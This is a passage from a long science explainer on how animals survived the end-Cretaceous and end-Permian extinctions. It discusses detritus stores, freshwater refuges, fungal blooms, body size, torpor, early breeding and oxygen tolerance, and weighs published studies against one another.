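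Decay has the opposite effect, because fungi and bacteria consume the same store. If a fraction *k* of the food rots each day, it lasts for (1/*k*) × ln(1 + *kS*/*c*). If decay alone would halve the store in a year, the pond's 600 kg would last only about 400 days. Cold would slow the rotting and reduce the appetite of cold-blooded animals, so the food in a chilled pond would last longer.

None of these changes makes the food last indefinitely, because even the material that streams wash in comes from a shrinking store on land. Detritus can delay starvation, but the animals survive only if photosynthesis resumes before the food runs out.

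Levinton (1996), in *Trophic group and the end-Cretaceous extinction*, objected that the store of food on the sea floor was too small to matter. Most deposit feeders depend on organic matter that sinks from the water above. When the phytoplankton died, that supply would have stopped too, and deposit feeders would have starved nearly as soon as filter feeders, possibly within three to six months. Levinton thought this especially likely on continental shelves. The nuculoids, a group of mud-feeding clams, had relatively low losses, but they may have survived because many lived in deeper water, they diversified more readily at high latitudes, or they resisted some danger other than hunger.

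Much of this disagreement depends on how long the darkness lasted. A six-month store of food might have been enough for the several months that Sheehan and Hansen had in mind, but not for nearly two years. There is some evidence that food kept reaching the deepest water, since *End-Cretaceous marine mass extinction not caused by productivity collapse* (2012) reports no significant extinction among single-celled feeders on the deep-sea floor. For shallow seas, Levinton's objection looks sound, because a mud-feeding animal there was only one step further from the phytoplankton than a filter feeder.

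### Land and river animals in Montana

The best-known numbers for the detritus hypothesis come from Sheehan and Fastovsky (1992), *Major extinctions of land-dwelling vertebrates at the Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary, eastern Montana*. Using a large database of vertebrate fossils from just below and just above the boundary, they divided the species into freshwater and land-dwelling ones. After correcting for rare species, which collectors can easily miss, they found that 90% of the freshwater species survived but only 12% of the land-dwelling ones. They suggested that the difference was largely due to food, since land animals depended on growing plants while river animals may have got much of their organic carbon from detritus.

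The 12% survival rate for land-dwelling species in Montana is much lower than the rate in Clemens's table, where two-thirds of the mammal genera from western North America survived. The rates differ partly because Clemens counted genera rather than species, and partly because the Montana figure includes dinosaurs.

A more serious difficulty is that water also protected animals from the heat. Sheehan later joined Robertson in arguing in *The Two-Extinction Model for the K-Pg Extinctions* that heat and fire killed the land animals, and that darkness killed the marine ones months to years later. If that is right, most of Montana's land animals died before they could starve, and the contrast between 90% and 12% is weak evidence about food.

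Lizards and snakes don't fit the detritus hypothesis well either. An abstract listed alongside *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event* estimates that 75 to 84% of them died out in the western interior of North America, and suggests that they suffered more than other small vertebrates. Many small lizards eat insects, as did the mammals that Sheehan and Hansen counted as protected. Access to insects was evidently not enough to protect lizards, even though a lizard needs far less food than a mammal of the same size. Archibald and Bryant, who assembled the Montana database, concluded that no single cause could explain how patterns differed between groups and environments.

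### Why fresh water lost less than the sea

Comparing freshwater and marine animals is a better way to study the effects of darkness, because water shielded both from the heat. The ecologist William Lewis, one of Robertson's co-authors, told HuffPost that freshwater environments lost 10 to 22% of their species and marine ones about half. Only about 10% of the major groups of bony fish died out, while all six groups of turtles and most or all groups of amphibians had survivors.

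These percentages are not strictly comparable. Scientific American gives the marine loss as half of all species, whereas Than (2013), in *Freshwater Creatures Less Affected by Dino-Killing Asteroid*, gives it as up to half of the groups, which would mean a larger loss of species. The marine figures also come mainly from shelled invertebrates, and the freshwater figures from vertebrates. *Onset of Late Cretaceous diversification in Europe's freshwater gastropod fauna* notes that researchers have studied freshwater invertebrates comparatively little, although they make up about 85% of freshwater species today. So the low freshwater losses are better established for fish, turtles and amphibians than for freshwater life as a whole.

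Robertson and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference, one of which is the supply of detritus, or dead organic matter. Water draining through the surrounding soil carries detritus into rivers and lakes, but most of the ocean is too far from land to receive much of it. After the impact there would have been plenty of dead vegetation to wash in, so freshwater animals had both a store of detritus and a continuing supply. Detritus feeders in the sea also seem to have had low extinction rates, according to Robertson and colleagues, but their food would have been replaced more slowly.

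Oxygen may have been as important as food. Decay uses up oxygen, so a pond full of rotting leaves can suffocate the animals that feed on them. Algae replace some of the oxygen in daylight, but in the dark it has to come from the air, and a fast-flowing stream absorbs it much better than still water. But many pond animals already survive low oxygen under ice every winter.

Many freshwater animals can also become dormant by burying themselves or their eggs in mud. Dormancy lowers *c* in the formula because a dormant animal hardly eats, so it can survive the darkness on a small store of food or none. Lewis told Than that dormancy also occurs in the sea but is unusual there, because most marine animals don't need it.

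Finally, some stretches of river would have stayed warmer than others because groundwater flowed into them. In Brugger and colleagues' mildest simulation, the land cooled by 47 °C. By the formula given earlier for heat in soil, three years of that cooling would lower the temperature 20 m down by only about 2 °C. Springs fed from that depth could have kept small areas free of ice while the rest of the river froze. Groundwater might also have warmed a few places along the coast, but not the open ocean.

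Robertson told Than that dormancy and the availability of these pockets were probably more important than detritus. This change of emphasis is notable because Sheehan, a co-author, first proposed the detritus explanation. It also makes the freshwater record weaker support for the detritus hypothesis alone, since a turtle that spent the winter buried near a warm spring may have needed very little food of any kind.

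Fastovsky praised the 2013 model for setting out how a mass extinction might have worked, but objected that its timing can't be tested. Fastovsky took the model to imply that marine food chains collapsed sooner than freshwater ones, and present dating methods can't separate events a few months or years apart in rocks of this age. Robertson disagreed with that reading and thought both collapsed at about the same speed, with lakes and rivers recovering sooner. The same dating problem affects Robertson's version. A more practical test, which requires fossils but no precise dates, would be to compare how often freshwater species survived with and without a dormant stage, or in fast and still water.

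It also requires fossils from more places. Robertson acknowledged that the evidence for freshwater survival came entirely from a small region of Montana, and that similar evidence would be difficult to find elsewhere. European turtles provide a partial check. *Island life in the Cretaceous* reports that two groups adapted to land disappeared at or before the boundary, while an aquatic group, the dortokids, survived it. But one of the land groups has no known fossils from the last part of the Cretaceous, so it may have died out before the boundary. A second aquatic group probably died out in Europe too, and closely related aquatic turtles later replaced it.

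Fish fossils give only uncertain evidence that fresh water was a refuge. Gars, bowfins and double-armoured herrings all survived in rivers and lakes, and all three were thought to have lost their marine members at the boundary. However, *An Eocene paraclupeid fish (Teleostei, Ellimmichthyiformes) from Bolca, Italy* described a double-armoured herring from marine rocks at least ten million years younger than the impact. Either some of these herrings survived in the sea without leaving known fossils, or a freshwater line returned to it. Fresh water may still have been a refuge for gars and bowfins, but their absence from later marine rocks doesn't prove it.

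Freshwater fish extinction in the Denver Basin of Colorado was localised and sporadic, according to an abstract listed alongside *The end-Cretaceous plant extinction*. One would expect patchy losses if survival depended on local springs, currents and supplies of detritus, though chance could also produce them.

### Worm burrows just above the boundary

On land, the most direct evidence of animals feeding on detritus soon after the impact comes from Mud Buttes in North Dakota. Chin, Pearson and Ekdale (2013), in *Fossil Worm Burrows Reveal Very Early Terrestrial Animal Activity*, found crowded networks of horizontal burrows about 6 cm above the boundary clay. The 50 burrows they measured averaged about 5 mm wide. In one small patch, at least 23 of them covered roughly 30% of the surface. No worm bodies remain, but the burrows' size and layout, and what seem to be tiny droppings, closely match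 those of modern earthworms that eat their way through soil.

Chin and colleagues estimated the age of the burrows from the rate at which sediment builds up. The clay and the burrows are separated by about 1 cm of dark shale, which would have taken 112 to 127 years to form, and 5 cm of coal, which would have taken 80 to 320 years per centimetre. Together, these layers would have taken 512 to 1,727 years. But worms dig below the surface, so the ground above them was higher and younger than the layer they burrowed into. Allowing for a burrowing depth of 1 to 20 cm dates the worms to about 650 to 4,300 years after the impact. The researchers thought that less than 10,000 years was a safe estimate even if the upper figure was out by a factor of two.

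Large numbers of worms would have been valuable prey. Fossil leaves from the period show less of the damage that specialised insects cause, which suggests that many leaf-eating insects had died out. Small mammals, birds, amphibians and reptiles that had eaten those insects could have switched to worms, although nobody has found direct evidence that they did.

The burrows can't show what happened in the first years. At the deposition rates Chin and colleagues used, two years of darkness would leave less than a fifth of a millimetre of shale, and the burrows are 6 cm higher up. The worms may have fed on dead plants throughout the darkness, or died out locally and returned from elsewhere centuries later. By the time they dug these burrows, plants had been growing long enough to form a layer of coal, so the worms were no longer living on food left over from the Cretaceous.

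Earthworms had advantages besides food. Soil protected them from the heat, their egg cocoons can stay unhatched until conditions improve, and adults can become inactive or dig deeper. They are good candidates for survivors, but we could not infer from their survival which of these advantages they needed.

### Seeds and the survival of birds

Many plants produce seeds that can remain in the soil for years without rotting, because they are alive, dormant and protected by a tough coat, so *k* is small in the formula with decay. An animal that could find and crack these seeds had food long after leaves and fruit had gone.

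Eating seeds may help explain why modern birds survived when their closest relatives did not. In *Dental Disparity and Ecological Stability in Bird-like Dinosaurs*, Larson and colleagues (2016) used the variety of tooth shapes among small feathered dinosaurs to check whether they were already declining before the impact. The Royal Ontario Museum's account of the study, *NEW RESEARCH*, reports that these dinosaurs and the primitive toothed birds died out abruptly. Larson and colleagues also used models to infer early diets from living birds, and the results suggested that the ancestors of modern birds ate seeds, either entirely or as part of a mixed diet. Toothless beaks would have suited them to this diet. Similarly, some birds today return early after forest fires to eat the seeds left on the ground.

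As with the tree-dwelling mammals, habits inferred from living descendants can't show how many seed-eaters died.

Funston, Dudgeon and colleagues (2026) described a new dinosaur, *Infernogallus jamesi*, in *Fruit-eating adaptations in a Late Cretaceous oviraptorosaur (Theropoda)*. It weighed about 12 kg, had a toothless beak and ate plants, and its metabolism was probably similar to a bird's. Researchers have proposed most of these features as reasons why birds survived. *Infernogallus* allows at least a small test of those proposals, because it belonged to a group that left no survivors.

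Funston and colleagues think its diet made the difference. Its lower jaw could slide back and forth by up to 15 mm, about 14% of the skull's length, and ridges inside the beak would have mashed soft food like a mortar and pestle. Its bite was weak, and the skeleton contained no stomach stones for grinding tough plants. The best living match the team found was Pesquet's parrot, which eats the pulp of fruit and discards the seeds. If *Infernogallus* fed the same way, it depended on pulp that was available only in season and rotted quickly, and it discarded the seeds, which would have lasted.

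The case fits the seed hypothesis well and counts against the idea that a beak alone was enough. But it is only one species, and its diet is inferred from its jaws, not from stomach contents. *Infernogallus* was also much heavier than a small bird and would have needed more food each day. The species may also have died out before the impact. The two specimens with a measured position lay 9.85 m and 15.5 m below the boundary. At the deposition rates that Chin and colleagues used for slightly younger rocks in the same region, even the higher one lived more than 100,000 years before the impact.

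### Fungal blooms

Fungi need no light and can live on dead wood, which few animals digest. Rosanna Baker and Arturo Casadevall (2026) looked for traces of fungi in rocks from Colorado and North Dakota. They counted a layer as a fungal spike if at least half of its fungal and plant spores came from fungi. In the Colorado rocks, ScienceAlert reports, one spike coincides with the boundary, and fungi proliferated again, for longer, 2,000 to 10,000 years later. Earlier work in New Zealand had found a similar bloom after the impact, so the bloom may have been global.

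Other researchers may have missed these fungi because of the way such samples are usually prepared. According to Gizmodo's *The Dinosaurs Died—Then They Got Eaten by a Global Fungus Bloom*, the standard method uses strong acids, which can destroy fungal remains, and a sieve, which can lose the smaller spores. Baker and Casadevall used a gentler chemical that breaks up clay, and did not use a sieve.

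Their definition measures the fungal share of spores, though, and that share can rise without any growth in fungi. Suppose a layer normally contains 90 plant spores for every 10 fungal ones. If the plants then shed only a ninth as many, fungal spores make up half the total even though their number hasn't changed. But Baker and Casadevall have other evidence of growth. The boundary layer contains abundant fungal threads as well as spores, and the spores are about the size that well-fed fungi living on dead matter produce.

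Another fungal spike dates from roughly 10,000 to 30,000 years before the impact. It coincides with a cooling period that *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate-driven cooling event* places about 30,000 years before the extinction, during huge volcanic eruptions in India. Fungi can therefore become dominant without a mass extinction, so a spike alone is not a sign of one.

A fungal bloom could have turned indigestible wood into food for the insects and other small animals that eat fungi. But the fungi also consumed leaves and seeds that animals could have eaten directly, which would have made the stored food run out sooner.

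In 2005, Casadevall proposed a more ambitious hypothesis, that the fungi also gave mammals an advantage by causing more disease in dinosaurs. Most fungi grow poorly at mammalian body temperature, but fungal infections are common in reptiles and amphibians. In a world full of spores, warm-blooded mammals would have stayed healthier than cold-blooded dinosaurs. This version fails because most dinosaurs were probably warm-blooded too. Jimenez and Casadevall (2026), in *Did avian-like pulmonary anatomy increase the susceptibility of dinosaurs to fungal diseases?*, accept this and propose instead that dinosaurs were vulnerable because of their lungs. Like birds, dinosaurs had air sacs with a poor blood supply, where inhaled spores could settle.

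But birds have the same air sacs and survived. Jimenez and Casadevall acknowledge the problem and suggest that small size, feathers and a flexible diet compensated. In Live Science's *Did fungi give mammals an evolutionary edge after the dinosaur-killing asteroid hit?*, the palaeobotanist Andrew Flynn points out that cold-blooded turtles and crocodiles suffered less than mammals, while the hypothesis implies they should have suffered more. The hypothesis has little support and almost no direct evidence. Researchers have proposed a fungal infection during life in only one dinosaur, which died about 150 million years ago, long before the impact, and its disease may have been bacterial. The increase in spores in the rock is evidence of more decay, but not of more disease.

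Researchers have also reported a fungal spike from the end-Permian extinction, in layers from a few centimetres to almost a metre thick. *Disaster mycology* notes that this is controversial because the fossils resemble algae as well as fungi. Even if they are fungi, dead forests could have fed them and any animals that ate them for only a small part of the thousands of years of warming. Surviving animals therefore needed plants or algae to keep growing somewhere.

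## Small bodies, dormancy and flexible diets

Food runs out more slowly if the animals eating it need less. A store *S* eaten at rate *c* lasts for a time *S*/*c*, so halving *c* helps as much as doubling *S*. Small or cold-blooded animals need less food, as do animals that can lower their metabolism for a time. Animals that can eat many kinds of food also have a larger store to draw on.

### Why small size could help

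A warm-blooded animal's resting energy use rises with roughly the three-quarter power of its body mass. A 5-tonne dinosaur with a mammal's metabolism would therefore have used about 180 times as much energy as a 5 kg mammal (1,000^0.75). If a district had only enough food left for one such dinosaur, it could have supported about 180 of the mammals, which might have been enough to start a new population, as a single dinosaur could not.

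Small size helps a population when there is a little food to share, but an individual with no food at all survives longer if it is large. Body fat rises roughly in proportion to mass, faster than energy use does, so the time an animal can fast grows with about the quarter power of its mass. The dinosaur could have fasted more than five times as long as the mammal.

Small animals also tend to have larger populations, breed sooner and fit into more burrows and crevices. These advantages usually occur together. One way to separate their effects is to find species that break the pattern, such as small animals that breed slowly, but the fossil record has few good cases. Another is to vary them one at a time in a model.

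### A model of plankton in the dark

Ying and colleagues used the second approach for plankton, the drifting organisms of the open sea. Before the impact, their simulated ocean contained 99 types of plankton, which differed in body size and in how they obtained energy. These included phytoplankton, which photosynthesise; zooplankton, which eat other plankton; and mixotrophs, which do both. The researchers modelled foraminifera, single-celled zooplankton with chalky shells, as a separate group. They then cut the light to almost nothing for the first year, about 20% of normal for the second and 80% for the third.

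Most ocean models let plankton recover from any biomass, however small, so their plankton never go extinct. Ying and colleagues added a rule that a type dies out when its biomass falls below that of a single individual. A cell ten times as wide contains hundreds of times as much carbon, so large types reach this limit much sooner as their biomass shrinks.

| Group | Types before | Types after | Lost |
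|---|---|---|---|
| Phytoplankton | 23 | 8 | 65% |
| Mixotrophs | 29 | 9 | 69% |
| Zooplankton other than foraminifera | 31 | 5 | 84% |
| Foraminifera | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 99 | 22 | 78% |

In the model, no plankton larger than 2.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) survived, and most survivors lived at high latitudes, where light had dropped least and plankton were already adapted to dim conditions. The results broadly match the fossils, although the model slightly overestimates the extinction, since a few foraminifera did survive.

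To separate darkness from cold, the researchers ran the model again with the plankton in the dark but at their pre-impact temperature, and the losses hardly changed. When they restored the light and kept the cold, most types survived everywhere except at high latitudes, such as in the Southern Ocean. Adding only the carbon dioxide released by the impact had almost no effect. Darkness was therefore the main cause of death in the model. The model doesn't include direct harm to shells from acidified water, so the runs don't rule that out as a further cause.

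The researchers also gave every type the same biomass limit regardless of its size. They tested three limits spanning a hundredfold range, and none reproduced the fossil pattern. This is limited evidence because the original rule makes large plankton more vulnerable by design, so the survival of small ones is partly built in. But the comparison does show that the other effects of size in the model, such as differences in growth and feeding, were not enough to produce the pattern without that rule.

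Size does not fully explain which real plankton survived either. Many diatoms, fairly large algae with glassy shells, survived, while most of the smaller algae with chalky plates died out. Ying and colleagues attribute this mainly to how much light each group needed and where it lived. Many diatoms can also become dormant, an ability the researchers discuss but did not test in the model.

Mixed feeding seems to have helped too. All the foraminifera and chalky algae known to have survived could obtain energy in more than one way. In the model, mixotrophs, which both photosynthesize and feed, dominated the bloom after light returned, even though they were modelled as 70% less efficient than specialists at both. But they had lost slightly more types than phytoplankton during the darkness, so in the model their flexibility helped them more during the recovery than during the darkness.

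The evidence on size from other sea life is mixed. In *High extinction risk in large foraminifera during past and future mass extinctions*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2024) measured foraminifera that live on the sea floor. The typical genus that died out was about 3.5 times the volume of the typical survivor in the end-Permian extinction, and 3.9 times in the end-Cretaceous. They think low oxygen was an important reason, because oxygen has farther to travel to the centre of a large cell. But they cite earlier work in which small molluscs and fish suffered more than large ones in both extinctions.

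### The 5 kg limit on land

Palaeontologists often say that no land animal heavier than about 5 kg survived the end-Cretaceous extinction, though some put the limit at 10 kg. In Science News' *With dinosaurs out of the way, mammals had a chance to thrive*, the palaeontologist Nicholas Longrich gives the higher figure and notes that only a few places in North America preserve the first years after the extinction. This limit doesn't apply to fresh water, where much larger crocodiles and turtles survived.

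The best candidate for an exception is the sebecids, land-living predators related to crocodiles. In *A new notosuchian crocodyliform from the Early Palaeocene of Patagonia*, Bravo, Pol and colleagues (2025) described an early sebecid relative, *Tewkensuchus*, from rocks about 2.2 to 2.8 million years younger than the impact. They had only part of the skull and some other fragments, so they estimated a skull length of about 52 cm from the length of the forehead bone, and a body mass of about 300 kg from the proportions of living crocodiles.

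*Tewkensuchus* lived more than two million years after the impact, so its ancestors may have been a different size when the impact happened. To estimate their size, Bravo and colleagues placed *Tewkensuchus* on a family tree with its relatives and calculated which ancestral sizes would require the least evolutionary change overall. The method gave 332 to 443 kg for the lineage that crossed the boundary.

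Bravo and colleagues also describe two ways in which the usual rule could still hold. The ancestors may have spent more time in water and fed in rivers, where losses were lighter. Or they may have been small, like *Ogresuchus*, an early member of the group from Spain that weighed about 9 kg. In that case, the lineage's body mass would have had to double about five times in the two to three million years after the extinction to reach 300 kg. They consider a large ancestor more likely, and including *Ogresuchus* in the calculation did not change that result.

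The sebecids are a serious challenge to the rule but don't yet refute it, because nobody has found a large member of the group from just before the impact. Their size may also have been less of a disadvantage than it was for dinosaurs. Cold-blooded reptiles use very roughly a tenth as much energy as mammals of the same mass. If sebecids were cold-blooded, a 400 kg animal would have needed about as much food as a 19 kg mammal, and could have fasted much longer. Judged by its food needs, it would still have exceeded the limit, but by a factor of four instead of eighty.

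Many more of the exceptions are small animals that died out. The clearest example is the enantiornithines, which make up more than half of known Cretaceous bird species. In *New enantiornithine diversity in the Hell Creek Formation*, Clark, Atterholt and colleagues (2024) studied foot bones from some of the last enantiornithines, in Montana, and estimated that two species weighed about 1.2 and 1.7 kg. These were probably birds of prey, and smaller enantiornithines lived in the same region. All were well under 5 kg, yet the whole group disappeared. Clark and colleagues also mention a proposal that larger size helped the surviving branch of birds.

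### Mammal losses

Most mammals of the time were small, and most of their species died out too. According to Science News, Gregory Wilson found that at least 75% of mammal species disappeared from northeastern Montana, and Longrich and colleagues (2016) calculated that about 93% of 59 North American species died out, leaving about four. Turtles and salamanders in Montana lost only about a quarter of their species, although many turtles were larger than most of the mammals.

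Survival is much lower in these figures than in Clemens's table, where 16 of 24 mammal genera survived. Counting species rather than genera can't fully explain the gap, because four surviving species can belong to at most four genera. The likely reason is that a genus counts as a survivor if it includes any later species, even if nobody has found that species' Cretaceous ancestor. The 93% figure may therefore be too high.

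The choice of figure also affects how strongly the dinosaurs' extinction supports a size limit. If the 22 dinosaur genera in Clemens's table had one species each, and every species faced the same risk as mammals, the chance of all 22 dying out would be about 0.2% with a 75% risk and about 20% with a 93% risk. At the higher risk, the loss of every dinosaur in western North America alone would hardly need a special explanation. The case for a size limit depends more on the disappearance of large land animals from other continents as well.

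Small size seems to have been nearly necessary for survival on land, but it was far from sufficient. For example, *Didelphodon*, a mammal of about 5 kg with a bite strong enough to crush bone, died out. To explain which small animals survived, researchers have looked mainly at diet and dormancy.

### Flexible diets and food webs

Insects provide particularly direct evidence for flexible diets because they leave characteristic damage on leaves. Science News describes a study in which Michael Donovan examined 3,646 fossil leaves from Patagonia. Leaf miners, whose young tunnel inside leaves, usually feed on one plant species or a few close relatives. Every type of mine found before the impact was missing afterwards, although new types appeared later. Damage from insects that eat many kinds of plants continued after the impact. Like seed-eating birds, these insects could eat whatever food remained.

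The broadest study of vertebrates is *Shifts in food webs and niche stability shaped survivorship and extinction*, by García-Girón, Chiarenza and colleagues (2022). They used more than 1,600 fossil records of over 470 genera from western North America, covering about 18 million years before the extinction and four million after. They sorted the animals into guilds, groups that shared a habitat, body size and type of diet. One guild might contain small land-living meat-eaters.

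Fossils rarely show who ate whom, so the researchers inferred links from where animals lived. For each guild, they measured how much its members differed between every pair of fossil sites. They adjusted these differences for climate, geography and how thoroughly people had collected at each site. They then calculated the partial correlation between each pair of guilds *i* and *j*:

partial correlation = −*p*ᵢⱼ / √(*p*ᵢᵢ *p*ⱼⱼ)

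Here the *p* values come from inverting the table of covariances between guilds. The result measures how closely two guilds change together from site to site after accounting for all the other guilds. The method sets weak links to zero, and the remaining links form the network.

In the last six million years of the Cretaceous, small land animals became much better connected within food webs. The links of very small plant-eaters and small meat-eaters were almost ten times as strong as in the preceding interval. Most small land vertebrates, including mammals, had also spread into a wider range of habitats, while the dinosaurs' range of habitats had hardly changed. García-Girón and colleagues suggest that this expansion helped mammals survive, and that the dinosaurs' stable way of life made them vulnerable when food chains collapsed.

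This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the networks can't establish it. The researchers say that the links do not necessarily show cause. A link may mean that one guild ate another, competed with it, or responded to something they had not measured. Each network also averages over several million years, so none shows what animals ate during the darkness. All the data come from one part of one continent.

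Comparing small animals with dinosaurs also doesn't separate the effects of flexibility and size. García-Girón and colleagues accept that size alone can't explain why enantiornithines and some very small dinosaurs died out. They suggest that abundance, a mixed diet, fast development and flexible behaviour helped other small animals survive. A more informative comparison would test whether, among mammals of similar size, those with wider diets or habitats survived more often. Wilson's finding that specialised plant-eaters suffered more than other mammals supports this explanation. So does the observation that mammals in Montana during the first 200,000 years after the impact tended to have sharp teeth suited to eating insects.

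### Torpor in mammals

Small animals starve quickly, but torpor, a state of lowered metabolism and body temperature, could have prevented this. Small mammals in deep hibernation often use only about 5% of their normal resting energy. At that rate, fat that would normally last 10 days would last 200.

Two studies of living mammals suggest how this might have worked after the impact. Nowack, Cooper and Geiser (2016), in *Cool echidnas survive the fire*, tracked the body temperature and activity of echidnas, spiny egg-laying mammals, before, during and after a controlled burn. All but one of the animals in the burned area survived. They stayed inactive for a day or more after the fire and let their body temperature fall substantially. For weeks afterwards they stayed in their old territories, where they were less active and had lower average body temperatures than before the fire.

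In the other study, Barry Lovegrove and colleagues looked at tenrecs, rabbit-sized mammals from Madagascar. Hopkin explains in *Mammals Might Have Slept Through Dino Destroyer* that the researchers fitted two dozen animals with temperature recorders and released them. Dogs, snakes and poachers killed most of them, but a couple dug into the sand and hibernated until the researchers dug them up nine months later.

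Nine months of hibernation would cover much of the darkness after the impact, but less than half of the nearly two years in the dust simulations. A tenrec-like animal would have needed at least one good period of feeding between hibernations. Cold is a greater problem, because a hibernating mammal has to burn extra fat to avoid freezing when the soil gets too cold. The tenrecs hibernated in warm tropical sand, but in Brugger and colleagues' mildest simulation, a shallow burrow on land would eventually have been almost as cold as the frozen surface. Torpor would have worked much better on a mild coast, or if the winter was milder than simulated.

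Torpor might help explain why some mammals survived when no large dinosaur did, but it may explain little about which mammals survived. Echidnas and tenrecs belong to branches of the mammal family tree that separated long before the impact. If both inherited torpor from a common ancestor, many of the mammals that died out probably had it too. There is also no direct fossil evidence that any mammal used torpor during the impact winter.

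### Torpor in *Lystrosaurus*

The tusks of *Lystrosaurus*, the plant-eater that dominated South Africa after the end-Permian extinction, provide some fossil evidence of torpor. The tusks grew throughout life by adding layers of dentine, the hard tissue beneath tooth enamel. Regular fine lines mark normal growth, and thicker ones mark periods when growth nearly stopped. In living rodents that hibernate, thick lines occur close together.

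Whitney and Sidor (2020), in *Evidence of torpor in the tusks of Lystrosaurus from the Early Triassic*, cut thin sections from six tusks from Antarctica and four from South Africa. The regular growth lines were similarly spaced in both places, which suggests that the animals normally grew in much the same way. But the Antarctic tusks also had thicker stress lines in tight clusters, like those in the teeth of hibernating rodents. Antarctica was warmer then than it is now, but it already lay within the polar circle, so its winters were long and dark. The animals there most likely became torpid each winter.

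Whitney and Sidor call the results preliminary, and ten tusks are a small sample. The South African tusks have no such clusters, whether they date from before or after the extinction. No one has found a community of Permian land vertebrates in Antarctica, so *Lystrosaurus* may have begun using torpor only when it spread there. The tusks are good evidence that its physiology was flexible, but they don't show that it survived the extinction because of torpor. Winter torpor would have helped only if summers still provided enough food each year.

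### Early breeding

When hard conditions last for generations, a species can survive high mortality if enough animals breed before they die. Botha-Brink, Codron and colleagues (2016), in *Breeding Young as a Survival Strategy during Earth's Greatest Mass Extinction*, looked for signs of early breeding in the bones of 103 South African therapsids, including *Lystrosaurus*. Permian animals typically had several growth marks, which showed that they had taken years to mature. Early Triassic ones usually had none, or only one or two. Even the largest Triassic *Lystrosaurus* in the sample was still growing quickly when it died.

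The researchers also compared the skull lengths of 246 *Lystrosaurus*. Most skulls from the Permian species were medium-sized, while most from the Triassic species were small and few were large. Poor preservation is unlikely to explain the scarcity of large skulls, because large skeletons usually preserve better than small ones. Since the Triassic animals were extremely common but seem to have died young, Botha-Brink and colleagues concluded that they must have bred while still growing.

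They then simulated populations with low survival in an unpredictable environment. More than 40% of the populations went extinct, but fewer than 3% did when the animals bred earlier. Having more young without breeding earlier did not lower the risk of extinction.

The age at which a species begins breeding matters greatly when death rates are high. If half the animals die each year, 25% live to two but only about 3% live to five. A species that begins breeding at five would need eight times as many young as one that begins at two for the same number to reach breeding age. Even then, it would depend on a few old adults, and one bad year could kill them all.

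The simulations show that early breeding could have made a large difference, but they are not evidence that it happened. The age at which *Lystrosaurus* first bred is unknown, and the bones show none of the usual signs of maturity. Dying young may also have been more a result of conditions in South Africa than a feature of the genus. Kulik, Lungmus and colleagues (2021), in *Living fast in the Triassic*, found that Chinese *Lystrosaurus* were larger on average and that their growth had paused more often. *Preliminary bone histological analysis of Lystrosaurus* reports that many Chinese animals lived at least to near adulthood, and suggests that a milder climate was the reason.

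Benoit, Fernandez and Botha (2026), in *The first non-mammalian synapsid embryo from the Triassic of South Africa*, think large eggs may have helped *Lystrosaurus* survive. They used X-ray scans to study a tightly curled *Lystrosaurus* whose lower jaw had not yet fused, which suggests that it died inside an egg. They estimate that the egg weighed about 115 g, large for the animal's size. A large egg holds enough yolk for the young to hatch well developed and feed themselves without milk. However, one embryo can't show whether species that died out bred differently.

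### Smaller animals after the end-Permian extinction

Benoit and colleagues used published body mass estimates of about 9 to 50 kg for Triassic *Lystrosaurus*, so the 5 kg limit did not apply to the end-Permian extinction. Land animals in South Africa did become smaller on average, a kind of change that palaeontologists call the Lilliput effect. It can happen because large species die out, surviving species shrink, or new small species evolve, and only the first of these would show that small size protected a species.

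In *Body Size Reductions in Nonmammalian Eutheriodont Therapsids*, Huttenlocker (2014) tried to separate these causes using 72 species of cynodonts and their relatives, the therocephalians. Their average size fell after the extinction and later recovered. Huttenlocker found no burst of new small species and concluded that the average fell mainly because medium-sized and large predators died out. At least one predator, *Moschorhinus*, also became smaller, but it was among the survivors that later disappeared from South Africa.

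*Lystrosaurus* is harder to interpret. Botha (2020), in *The paleobiology and paleoecology of South African Lystrosaurus*, notes that the two species that became abundant in the Triassic were smaller than the two Permian ones. But the Triassic fossils may be small because most of the animals died before they were fully grown, even though they could have reached the size of the Permian species. In that case, their small size was a result of the harsh conditions and did not help them survive.

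Researchers have also attributed the survival of *Lystrosaurus* to a diet of tough plants, tolerance of many habitats, an unusual ability to cope with heat, and burrowing, for which burrow casts provide some evidence. It may have had all of these advantages.

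## Tolerance of heat and low oxygen in the end-Permian seas

Several of the groups of sea animals that suffered most in the end-Permian extinction still have living members, so biologists can test their tolerance in a tank by warming the water and letting the oxygen run down. They can't do this for *Lystrosaurus*, which is extinct. Tolerance mattered more in this extinction than in the end-Cretaceous one, because no animal could wait out thousands of years of warming.

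### Why warm water suffocates animals

Most sea animals are cold-blooded, so they are as warm as the water around them. Warming speeds up the chemical reactions in their bodies, and a rise of 10 °C roughly doubles the oxygen they use. But seawater in contact with the air contains about a sixth less oxygen at 25 °C than at 15 °C.

Warm water holds less oxygen than cold water, but this matters less at the surface than at depth. Oxygen enters an animal's body because its pressure is higher outside than inside, and in surface water the atmosphere keeps the outside pressure at about 21 kilopascals (kPa), whatever the temperature. Deeper water has no contact with the air, so it has only the oxygen it held when it sank, which bacteria and animals gradually use up. Warmer water starts with less oxygen and runs out sooner. A warm surface layer also floats on the colder water below, which slows the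 mixing that would bring more oxygen down.

The Metabolic Index combines supply and demand in one number. Payne and colleagues explain that its inventors first used it to test whether oxygen limits where species live in today's ocean. The formula is:

Φ = A₀ · Bⁿ · pO₂ · exp[(E₀/k)(1/T − 1/T_ref)]

- Φ is the ratio of the oxygen the water can supply to the oxygen a resting animal needs.
- A₀ is the species' tolerance of low oxygen at a reference temperature. For an animal of standard size, 1/A₀ is the lowest oxygen pressure that meets its resting needs.
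- B is body mass, and the exponent n sets how tolerance changes with size.
- pO₂ is the oxygen pressure in the water.
- E₀ is the species' temperature sensitivity, in electronvolts (eV). The higher it is, the faster tolerance falls as the water warms.
- k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin.
- T is the water temperature and T_ref the reference temperature, both in kelvin.

Researchers find A₀ and E₀ by sealing an animal in a chamber and recording its breathing as it uses up the oxygen. Eventually the oxygen pressure falls so low that the animal can't take in enough even at rest, and at that pressure Φ equals 1 by definition. Repeating the test at several temperatures gives E₀. Most species have a positive E₀, but a few have a negative one and tolerate low oxygen better as the water warms.

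An animal at Φ = 1 has only enough oxygen to rest. Feeding, growing, breeding and escaping predators raise its oxygen needs to between 1.5 and 7 times the resting level, depending on the species. Where Φ is below this multiple, called Φ_crit, individuals may live for a while but a population can't persist. Researchers estimate Φ_crit by calculating Φ at the edge of a species' current range.

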